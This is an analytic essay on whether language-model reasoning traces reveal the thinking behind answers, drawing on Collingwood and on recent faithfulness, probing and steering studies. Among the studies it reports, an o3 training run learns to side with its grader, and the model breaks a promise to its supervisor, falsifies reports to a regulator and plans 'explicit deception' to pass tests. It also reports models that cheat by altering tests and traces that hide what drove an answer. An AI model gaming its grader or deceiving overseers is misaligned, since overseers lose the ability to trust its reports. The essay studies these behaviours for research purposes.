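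Currie's argument rests mostly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. She quotes its statement that it has no personal preferences, though she acknowledges that someone might attribute this to its training. She also says that ChatGPT tracks which words occur together and cannot reason about relations, such as x being less than y. That is very hard to maintain about models that find new proofs. Her better argument comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that someone who really believes women are men's intellectual equals is not only ready to say so but also, for instance, unsurprised when a woman makes an intelligent remark. Currie claims that telling ChatGPT something new has no such effects on what it does elsewhere, and researchers can test this.

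In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's output has literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have them. But Goldstein and Levinstein separate whether an output has meaning from whether there is a mind behind it. If someone who knows no French reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script, the sentences may mean nothing when he says them, but he still has beliefs and desires. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a reader should treat a trace less like the rector's daughter's confession, which the constable used by asking what she meant by it, and more like Richard Roe's footprints, which can still be good evidence.

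### Treating a model as an agent

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs among a thing's parts. According to interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, something has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complicated ways that are best explained by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Its desires are the goals its behaviour promotes, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the behaviour to promote those goals. On this view, calling something an agent means choosing a way of explaining it. This fits well with the reading of Collingwood on which the inside and outside of an event stand for two kinds of explanation.

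Goldstein and Levinstein find the most striking evidence in coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. A coding agent breaks a large objective into smaller ones, often writes out a plan, runs tests on its code and tries something else when the plan fails. A test written beforehand is a standard of success in just the sense that the malaria researcher has one. Ordinary traces contain small versions of this. Having reached 21, a model might multiply 21 by 51 and 21 by 22 to see whether it gets 1071 and 462 back. (It does, although this shows only that 21 divides both numbers and not that nothing larger does.)

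A model can write "let me check" without checking anything, so cases where a check fails and the model goes back are more interesting. Even then, the standard of success may come from training and not be the model's own. A baby's sucking succeeds if it gets milk, and natural selection explains why it usually does, though the baby has no idea of success. R1-Zero's habit of writing "wait" could be similar, if it spread only because it led to higher scores. A coding agent that reads the error message and changes the right line is harder to explain this way, because training can't have produced a separate habit for every bug.

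Goldstein and Levinstein leave it open whether models have beliefs and goals. Their reasons for doubt include that a user sets an agent's goals, that it starts each session with a blank memory, and that its dispositions may be a patchwork left by different stages of training. The first wouldn't have troubled Collingwood, since a mason who builds what the client ordered still builds it on purpose. They think the most serious doubt is that a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which is odd for something that pursues a goal. They suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and aims, so that the one playing chess doesn't share the aims of the one writing poetry. Or perhaps a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior, and the model doesn't always say what it believes.

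An interpretationist has to choose between such suggestions by asking which best explains the behaviour, but sometimes several fit the behaviour so far equally well. A pupil who loves history and one who loves good marks may hand in the same essays for years. A reader who re-thinks one of the essays will understand its argument but could easily be wrong about why the pupil wrote it.

### Whose purpose the reader recovers

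Some of that variety would make sense if the thinker in a trace were a character. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and a good way to predict a text is to work out what its writer would say next. The deliberation in a trace might then belong to a careful problem-solver the model is portraying. Currie denies that ChatGPT has a point of view but accepts that we can imagine the goals of a character in a novel.

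In his lecture on the historical imagination, Collingwood compared historians with novelists. Both build a picture in which people's motives, circumstances and actions fit together. The novelist's picture only has to make sense, but the historian's also has to be true, which means placing it in the one real world and justifying it from evidence. A reader can find a model's trace as coherent as a novel and still learn nothing from it about what happened in the model.

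Inspector Jenkins is a useful example because Collingwood invented him. Any reader can re-think the inspector's inference from the clean floor to Richard's innocence, even though no inspector ever drew it. Collingwood thought the argument through, but not as Jenkins does, since he presumably knew from the start that the rector was guilty and put the gloves in the story for Jenkins to find. If a trace is like a detective story, the model might settle on an answer first and then portray someone discovering it.

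An author can give a character a grief he has never felt, but he can't give her a valid proof of a new theorem unless somebody has worked it out. So if we call the thinker in the mathematics of autumn 2026 a character, the model that wrote her still did the thinking. The distinction between model and character matters more when a trace mentions motives, because a model could write "I want to be honest with my supervisor" for a character without wanting that itself.

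The purpose might also come from training, though training can instil a purpose that the developers never intended. Developers reward a model when its work gets a good mark, hoping that it will learn to do good work, but it may learn to aim for good marks instead.

### Models that side with their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader here is any automated process that scores the model's work. As with the two pupils, nobody can detect reward-seeking while the grader rewards what users and developers want. So the researchers gave models false beliefs, according to which the grader rewarded something different from what users and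 developers wanted.

They started with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. They made two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented memos, news articles, textbooks and the like. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader preferred comprehensions and that users preferred loops, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. No document described how a model behaves, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If p is the share of answers with comprehensions when the grader supposedly likes them, and q is the share when the users do, the measure is

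log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)),

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. Taking logarithms of the odds allows for the fact that a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers set two preferences against each other because simpler trials had given misleading results. In those trials, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it only that European law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded in its trace that the leadership must want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. They checked the improved method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It nearly always identified whom a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

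Then they examined four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using a version of the run without safety training. For each stage, they made 36 retrained models and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The tendency to follow the grader grew from the early stage to the late one, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When a conflict didn't involve the grader, the results were much the same at every stage.

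Højmark and his co-authors also used the method to study honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and must then either keep its promise or break it to complete the assignment. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the other way round.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
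|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from its belief that the grader wanted honesty.

This is hard to reconcile with Currie's claim that new information has no wider effects on what a model does. The researchers told the models something about a grader, and the models changed how they wrote lists and whether they kept promises. It is also hard to reconcile with the view of Gottlieb and colleagues, who count further training on text as extinction, because the training here seems to have worked by giving the model a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that the documents only linked the grader with comprehensions,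 and that a coding task is already associated with graders. But that doesn't easily explain the model that went from European law to the leadership's wishes, because it had to supply the connecting step itself.

In one trace that the researchers chose as an example, the late model recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It works out that the tests will fail if it stays honest, decides that it wants to complete the task, and describes its plan as "explicit deception". A reader can easily re-think this. The reasoning is discreditable, but it has an aim, a view of the situation and a standard of success, which is roughly what Collingwood asks of a politician. OpenAI's staff didn't set out to give the model this aim, so a reader who assumed that its purposes were its makers' would misunderstand it.

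The version that believed the grader rewarded honesty would be easier to misread. It rarely broke its promise, and a reader could explain this by saying that promises matter and the supervisor was relying on it. Those are good reasons, but the same model would probably have broken the promise if it had believed something else about the grader.

The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and retraining a model to change its beliefs may change other things about it. Models also differ a good deal. Redwood Research had trained two other models in a way that led them to cheat by altering the tests on their code. On comprehensions, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the retrained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points respectively.

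Højmark and colleagues counted both how often models mentioned their graders and how often they took actions aimed at them, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 models reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in some transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader in its trace.

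## Whether the trace shows the thinking that produced the answer

A trace that never mentions the grader can still read well, because the reasons the model gives may be good. But the trace doesn't show how those reasons are connected to the answer. Suppose three managers each file a memo that compares the costs of leasing and buying a van and recommends leasing. Ana did the sums to find out which was cheaper, and would have recommended buying if that had been cheaper. Ben's boss had said he liked leasing, so Ben looked at leasing first, found the figures acceptable, and stopped. Carla had already signed the lease, and wrote her memo because the auditors wanted one.

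The memos could be identical, and a reader could re-think the argument equally well from any of them. But Ana's reasoning produced her recommendation, Ben's contributed to his, and Carla's only defends a decision she had already made. Models seem to write traces of all three kinds. To tell them apart, researchers mostly either plant something in the question and check whether the model reports using it, or try to determine the model's answer before it finishes writing the trace.

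### Hints that models use and don't mention

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that made the problem well known. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by example questions whose right answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, but contained detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

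Those models came before the ones that developers train to reason at length. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models in "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". In experiments of this type, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a line stating that the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C with the hint, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another test that year, by James Chua and Owain Evans, R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such reasoning training. The training appears to make models mention hints more often, but the rate also depends a good deal on the test.

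More recent figures are higher. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer to the user. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither place, so nearly nine traces in ten did mention it. The hints and models differ from those of 2025, so the increase isn't an exact measure of progress. But the newer results suggest that someone who sees only a model's answer will miss far more than someone who reads the trace.

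Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace is not enough to explain an answer without a further check, and they think many researchers forget this. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces, and it classified 21.7% as relying on traces to reflect what the model was computing. Among medical papers, it was 14 out of 35.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that researchers have read too much into these experiments, because a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model does many things at once for every token, so any account a few paragraphs long has to leave most of them out. Ben's memo is incomplete in this way. It leaves out his boss's remark, but he really did work through its figures, and he would not have recommended leasing if they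 had been terrible.

They first repeated the usual experiment with three small models. One hint was that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, C. By the usual test, at least 80% of the traces accompanying changed answers were unfaithful. Then they replaced those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the trace had played no part in producing the answer, the answer should have stayed the same. In many settings it changed more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60% of the time.

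Their best evidence comes from a method called causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint could affect an answer. The hint could act directly, whatever the trace contains, or it could change the trace, which then changes the answer. Let x be the question and x′ the question with the hint. Let c be the trace the model writes for x, and c′ the one it writes for x′. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the two effects are the averages of

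direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers take a trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint and attach it to the question without the hint. Suppose the model normally gives answer C a probability of 10%. If adding the hint but keeping the trace written without it raises this to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If removing the hint but keeping the trace written with it gives 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points, which means the reasons in the trace can move the model toward C even when the professor's hint is absent.

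With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for Gemma. When the hint gave the answer away in a tag like those programmers use to label data, most of the effect was direct, so the model was behaving more like Carla.

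Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They had each model write 128 traces per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If n traces lead to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, this probability is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With the professor hint, it rose to nearly 90% for Gemma at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take such a rise as a sign that the models were leaving things out only for lack of room. But the probability has to rise with k unless c is zero or n. If 4 traces out of 16 mention the hint, there is a 25% chance that a single trace will mention it and about a 73% chance that at least one in a set of four will, though the traces are the same and a user normally has only one to read. They reply that the probability hardly rose for their other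 two hints in the small models, which they say shows that the kind of hint matters. That may be so, but the probability would hardly rise for any hint that models almost never mention.

They also acknowledge that the model they used to check traces for mentions of the hint was poor at it, as only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated some of the tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the results held.

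Barez and colleagues reply to the paper in one sentence, saying that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. This doesn't address the argument about what the omission proves. Part of the disagreement is over the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it includes every important cause of the answer, whereas Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as a separate matter. On the substance, both seem partly right. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have reached its answer through the reasons it gives. But a reader who wants to know why it answered C would want to hear about the professor, whom the trace doesn't mention.

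### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare what a model writes about its method with the method itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, in which the company's researchers identified groups of activations that stand for recognisable things and traced how they affect one another. They found that the model uses two routes at once to add 36 and 59 without writing anything down. One estimates the answer at somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, from a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

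When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anyone can re-think this correct way of adding 36 and 59, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to do sums by whatever means gave the right number.

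The example is weaker evidence against traces than it may seem, because the model gave its answer in one word and explained it only when asked. Its explanation is closer to a politician's memoirs, which Collingwood distrusted, than to notes made at the time. If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, those tokens would have been input to the answer, and the model might have used them. The example does show that a model can fluently describe a method it didn't use.

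Anthropic's researchers also looked at reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and they could see the model working out the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its text suggested. Another required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not calculate. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one in the activations. When they added a hint that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. The last step was to multiply by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. Its written reasoning presented 4 as following from 0.8, although the activations showed that it had derived 0.8 from 4.

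A reader who can't calculate cosines in her head would find nothing wrong with that line. Sometimes the text itself shows that the trace has left something out. Barez and colleagues describe a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It wrongly works out the third side as 16, but a few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter, 30. A reader who adds 5, 12 and 16 will get 33 and know that the 13 came from somewhere else. The rest of the trace may still have been useful to the model, since the model had to know which lengths to add.

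### Reading the answer before the trace ends

If a model has settled on its answer long before it stops writing, the later part of the trace can't have produced that answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), from Harvard and the AI company Goodfire, looked for such cases in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall of facts, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

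They tried to predict the model's final answer from the part of the trace it had written so far, in three ways:

- They trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations.
- They cut the trace off and made the model answer at once.
- They gave the text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the writer was heading for. It could decline to say, and they told it not to solve the question itself.

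For R1 on MMLU, the best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, about what guessing would get. This suggests that the successful probe was reading information already in the activations rather than computing the answers itself.

On the easy questions, the probe and the cut-off test could usually predict the answer from the start, while the model reading the text could do so only later. On the hard questions, all three started near chance and improved as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between how fast the probe and the reader of the text improve. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes predictable from the model's text at about the same rate as from its activations.

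| Model | Easy questions (MMLU) | Hard questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very clear for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Some of the gap on the easy questions may also come from the instructions. The researchers told Gemini not to use its own knowledge and to decline if in doubt, whereas a person who knew the fact would guess from the question alone what a well-informed model would answer.

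In one example from Boppana and colleagues, the question is what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such a trace performative. They are right that the text falsely portrays a model trying to decide, though "performative" suggests an audience, which R1 may not have had in mind.

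In a contrasting example, R1 had to say what a line of code would print in Python 3. It leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% after R1 had considered the options. At step 38, R1 turned to the differences between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's reading changed at about the same point. A reader who follows this correction is probably following the thinking that changed the answer.

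### Whether "wait" means anything

R1-Zero began to write "wait" much more often during training, and a reader of its algebra couldn't tell whether it had a reason to. Boppana and colleagues have some evidence about such moments in R1. They had Gemini mark every step where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation, or reconsidered. They report in their abstract that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in answers where the probe shows large shifts in belief.

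The figures support the weaker claim that R1 changed course more often when the probe was less confident. In 215 of the 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. R1 changed course about 20 times per thousand steps in these traces, compared with 45 times in the rest. It rarely backtracked outright, doing so about once per thousand steps in the first group and 3 times in the second. R1 also wrote "wait" fairly often when its answer never changed.

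The timing is less clear still. If "wait" marked a change of mind, we would expect it near a jump in the probe's reading. For R1 on the easy questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after such a jump. On the hard questions there was no such link, and for GPT-OSS the words sometimes seemed to come before the jump. The results also changed with the number of steps examined. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but poor evidence that it changed its mind at that point.

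### Hard questions and idle steps

Whether a model relies on its trace may not depend simply on how hard the question is. Several other experiments do show models relying on their traces. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the model could give the right answer after its first step in fewer than 5% of the cases it eventually got right, and its accuracy rose as it wrote more. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), nearly all the models became more likely to give their final answer as the researchers showed them more of their own traces.

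But Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found plenty of idle text on hard tasks too. They examined nine open models on seven sets of problems. After each step of a trace, they checked whether the model's activations already gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and whether the text had stated that answer. The two checks agreed at only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model had apparently settled on an answer but was still writing. This was the most common type of mismatch at every level of difficulty. Replacing the text of these steps hardly changed the models' accuracy.

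Li and colleagues also report that the tasks on which writing a trace helped most tended to be ones where the two checks agreed least. One possible explanation is that a trace can settle the answer early and then continue. *Drop the Act* (2026) gives an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. The model has to work out how far outside a dragon's reach someone can stand and still hit it. It first answers 1,200, then subtracts the dragon's reach and corrects this to 200, and then restates the answer. The subtraction changed the answer, and only the restatement had no effect. So a reader may need to judge separately whether each part of a trace contributed to the answer.

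*Drop the Act* also warns that if a model is stopped early and gives the right answer, this shows that the answer was available by then, but not whether the reasoning on the page had produced it. A model that puts 30% on an answer, the level Li and colleagues used, may only be leaning towards it, although they got similar results with levels from 10% to 50%.

### Deciding to use a tool

A model that works as an agent often has to decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine, or reply without one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether models make this decision before they start to reason about it. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests suit one of the available tools and others don't.

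They trained a probe on the activations just before the first token of the trace. For each model and collection, they measured how often the probe scored a request that led to a tool call higher than one that didn't; guessing would give 50%. The result was over 90% in all four combinations and over 95% in three. The probe's predictions got worse soon after the trace began but recovered by the end, when they matched what the model did almost perfectly.

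Then they used steering to test whether the activations they had found could change the decision. They averaged the activations from requests that led to a tool call, did the same for requests that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector v. While the model was running, they replaced its activations h with h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest setting, the share of decisions that changed was:

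| Model and requests | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions at all, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance.

Two other models then compared the steered traces with the originals. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B towards a tool on When2Call, 62 of 100 decisions changed, and the two judges classified 58 of these the same way. In 53 of the 58, the model had invented something to support the call, such as a fact, a default setting or a wish the user never expressed. In the other 5, it mentioned a good reason against the call and dismissed it. Pushing the model away from tools usually made it hesitate at much greater length instead.

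### "Play baby Shark"

In one example, a user asks for a children's song by typing "play baby Shark", and the only tool available is a function called set_volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that the user wants to hear a song, that the function can change the volume but can't play anything, and that it should say so. A reader can follow every step, and most people would do the same.

With steering towards a tool, the model calls set_volume and sets the volume to 100. Its trace goes roughly like this:

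| Line | What the model writes | Can a reader follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user said to play baby Shark, and the model needs to work out what they want. | Yes. |
| 2 | There is a function called set_volume, which changes the volume. | Yes, and it is true. |
| 3 | But the request is about playing music, not about the volume. | Yes. This is a good reason not to use the function. |
| 4 | "Wait", maybe they want to play the song, but the available tool is set_volume. | Barely. "Wait" promises a second thought, but the line only repeats what the model has already written. |
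| 5 | So maybe the user is asking for the song, and the function is set_volume. | No. Both halves are true, but "so" has nothing to connect. |
| 6 | So the correct action is to set the volume to 100. | No. Changing the volume won't play a song, and nobody mentioned 100. |
| 7 | Therefore, the call is set_volume with the volume at 100. | Yes, if one accepts line 6. |

By line 3 the model has everything it needs to refuse, as it did without steering. It introduces the decision in line 6 with "so", but the preceding lines contain no reason for that decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues print an ellipsis just before line 5, so the model may have written a little more there, but it is hard to think of a sentence that would justify line 6.

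Nothing in the trace suggests that the model thought the song was already playing with the sound off and the user wanted to hear it. A generous reader could repair the argument by assuming this, since turning up the volume would then be sensible and 100 would at least make the song audible. But the reader would be crediting the model with a reason the reader had made up. This is easy to do because most texts leave gaps that readers are right to fill. A historian who attributes a belief in devils to the traveller in the mountains has evidence that he held it.

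In this case we also know the missing cause, which was a vector the researchers had added to the activations. A reader could not have learned this from the trace, but the break in the argument was a useful clue that something other than the written reasons had influenced the model.

Other steered traces have no such break. A user asks for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the model has a function that finds salons by city. Without steering, it uses the function. When steered away from tools, it writes that the example in the function's instructions is "New York, NY", so Pleasanton might need a state as well. It goes back and forth, and finally asks the user for more details. The reasoning is fussy, but a cautious person might do the same, and a reader could follow it from beginning to end with no reason to suspect that the caution came from a steering vector.

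The worry about the state may still have affected the outcome. Steering may have made the model fussier, and the fussiness may then have led it to a consideration that decided the matter. That would resemble the traces that carried part of the professor's influence. The experiment leaves this open, because the researchers added the vector both while the model was reading the request and while it was writing. The vector could therefore have changed the reasoning throughout, and not only a decision made before the reasoning began. It may also be relevant that steering changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model wrote a trace than when it answered without one. On When2Call, pushing it towards a tool worked 62% of the time with a trace and 29% without. If the trace were only an excuse for a decision already made, it is not obvious why writing one should make the decision so much easier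 to change.

### Expecting an answer and then checking it

Even if an experiment can predict a decision before the reasoning starts, the decision may still depend on the reasoning. Doctors often suspect a diagnosis as soon as a patient walks in, and then examine him. If their suspicions are usually right, a colleague could predict most of their diagnoses from the first minute. A doctor's reasoning during the examination is still part of why she gives the diagnosis she expected, because she would change her mind if she found something unexpected.

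The probe may not have detected a decision. Anyone who reads "play baby Shark" and sees that the only tool changes the volume can predict that a sensible model won't call it. The activations before the first token have to contain information about the request and the tools, and a probe could learn to predict the outcome from that information even if the model hadn't decided yet. The steering results make it more likely that the probe detected something that affects the decision, but they don't show that the decision was complete at the start, because the steering continued throughout the trace.

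Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the probe's reading before the trace agreed with its reading at the end over 80% of the time, which they regard as striking. But there were only two possible decisions, so unrelated readings would agree about half the time if both decisions were equally common. In the remaining cases, which could be nearly one in five, the reading changed while the model was writing. Some of those changes may be probe errors. Others are probably cases where the reasoning led the model to a different decision from the one it started with, as one would hope if the reasoning mattered.

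The reply doesn't hold for every trace. A doctor's examination matters because a contrary result would have changed her diagnosis, but R1's three passes through the options for "New World Order" don't look like checks that could have changed its answer. Predicting the answer early can't distinguish a model that checks its first idea from one that only defends it, because the prediction is right in both cases whenever the model keeps that idea. To tell them apart, one would have to know what the model would have done if the check had failed.

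### What a trace is evidence of

Following the argument in a trace explains the model's answer only if the model used that reasoning to produce it. In that case, a reader who re-thinks the trace learns how the model reached its answer and can find its mistakes. If the model in the dragon example had stopped at 1,200, she could see that its answer was wrong because it had left out the subtraction.

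A trace that helped produce the answer is evidence of some of the model's reasons, but not of why it looked for those reasons or what else influenced it. Ben's company could learn from his memo that the lease was affordable and that this mattered to him, but it would be wrong to conclude that he would also recommend leasing under a boss who preferred to buy. Similarly, a reader of a trace that argues for C can take its reasons seriously, but shouldn't conclude that there was no professor because the trace doesn't mention one.

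A trace that defends an answer the model had already settled on is no evidence of how the model reached it, but it may still be good evidence that the answer is right. Barez and colleagues mention a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case and then justifies it from the textbook. A doctor can check the justification and treat the patient correctly, but she will find it hard to predict when the copying will go wrong. Such a trace is also evidence of what the model produces when it has to justify itself, much as Carla's memo shows what she expected the auditors to accept.

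Readers are most likely to misjudge whether a trace shows the thinking that produced an answer when the trace defends the answer well. A bad defence, like the jump from a song to a volume of 100, gives them a reason to look for another cause.

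## Reasoning that a reader cannot re-think

Ben's and Carla's memos left out what had really decided the matter, but anyone could follow the sums in them. In some traces, a reader can't follow the reasoning at all. The words may be unrelated to the problem or make no sense to her, or the model may do difficult work without writing any of it down.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trace has to mean anything to help the model that writes it. They thought this nearly impossible to settle for a model like DeepSeek-R1, which writes dozens of pages in ordinary language that readers can interpret in several ways. So they trained small models from scratch, with about 380 million weights each, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, where a program could check every line of the trace.

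The working imitated A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the number left to the goal, and it always continues from the cell with the lowest total. The estimate here is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Suppose the start is in column 1, row 3, and the goal is in column 2, row 5. The cell in column 1, row 4 is one step from the start (c1) and has an estimate of 1 + 1 = 2 (c2), so its line in the trace is "create 1 4 c1 c2". When the search continues from that cell, the trace gets a matching line that begins with "close". A reader who knows the algorithm can re-think such a trace as she would Euclid's divisions.

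Some models learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its own A* trace and a correct path. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but the researchers had shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different one. They then tested every model on 1,000 new mazes of each kind:

| Trained on | Tested on | Solved, after training on the right traces | Solved, after training on swapped traces |
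|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Mazes without loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random mazes with loops | Random mazes with loops | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random mazes with loops | Cave-like mazes | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes and their paths, without traces, solved only 10% of new loop-free mazes. So the swapped traces helped a great deal, although they described the wrong mazes. When models trained on the swapped traces found a correct path, the trace they produced before it was never a valid search of the maze they were solving.

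The right traces weren't perfectly reliable either. Among the correct paths from the model trained on random mazes with loops, 81.1% followed a valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained this model further with reinforcement learning, using the same kind of group scoring as DeepSeek. The share of such mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid search fell to 43.4%. By their standard, a single illegal line makes the whole trace invalid, though a reader can often follow an argument that contains one slip. But allowing for single slips doesn't solve the problem of the swapped traces.

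A general might prepare for each battle by reading aloud an account of an older battle on different ground, and fight better when he does. A historian could re-think the tactics in the account, but she could not learn from them why he put his cavalry on the left. Studying the account more closely would not help, because the reasons in it concern another battlefield. That text cannot, even in principle, give her his reasons, but he may well have had some, and she might find evidence of them elsewhere.

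### Dots in place of steps

Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman had already tried text with no content in a 2024 paper, "Let's think dot by dot". According to Wenshuo Wang's summary of such results in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), meaningless strings can partly replace the content of a trace on some tasks and keep much of the benefit. This can happen because every extra token, even a dot, gives a model more computation before the answer. Similarly, people sometimes tap on the table while they do a sum in their heads, and a reader could learn nothing about the sum from a complete record of the taps.

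Zaman and Srivastava replaced traces with three dots and found that the answer often changed. This suggests that the content of those traces mattered, but three dots also give a model far less room to compute than a full trace, so the lost computation could also explain the result.

In the maze experiments, the researchers also tried swapping only a share of the traces. Swapping a small share made the model worse, but it recovered as the share grew, until it did as well as the original or better. The share shouldn't have mattered if the traces helped merely by giving the model more tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the traces need to be consistent but don't have to be correct. Perhaps a model trained on two kinds of trace can't determine which kind to write, and so benefits less from either.

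The length of a trace is also a poor guide to how hard a model is thinking. On mazes like those it had learned from, the model trained on loop-free mazes wrote longer traces where A* needed more operations, but on an unfamiliar kind of maze the connection disappeared. When the researchers gave it 100 easy grids with no walls between start and goal, it solved 5 and often went on writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Its long traces there were a sign that the grids were unlike the mazes it was trained on.

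### The case against calling traces thoughts

Valmeekam and colleagues compare readers of traces to people looking at the inkblots of a Rorschach test, who see in phrases like "aha" and "let me think" what they expect to see. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the user's prompt. If T is the task and A the addition, then A is useful when

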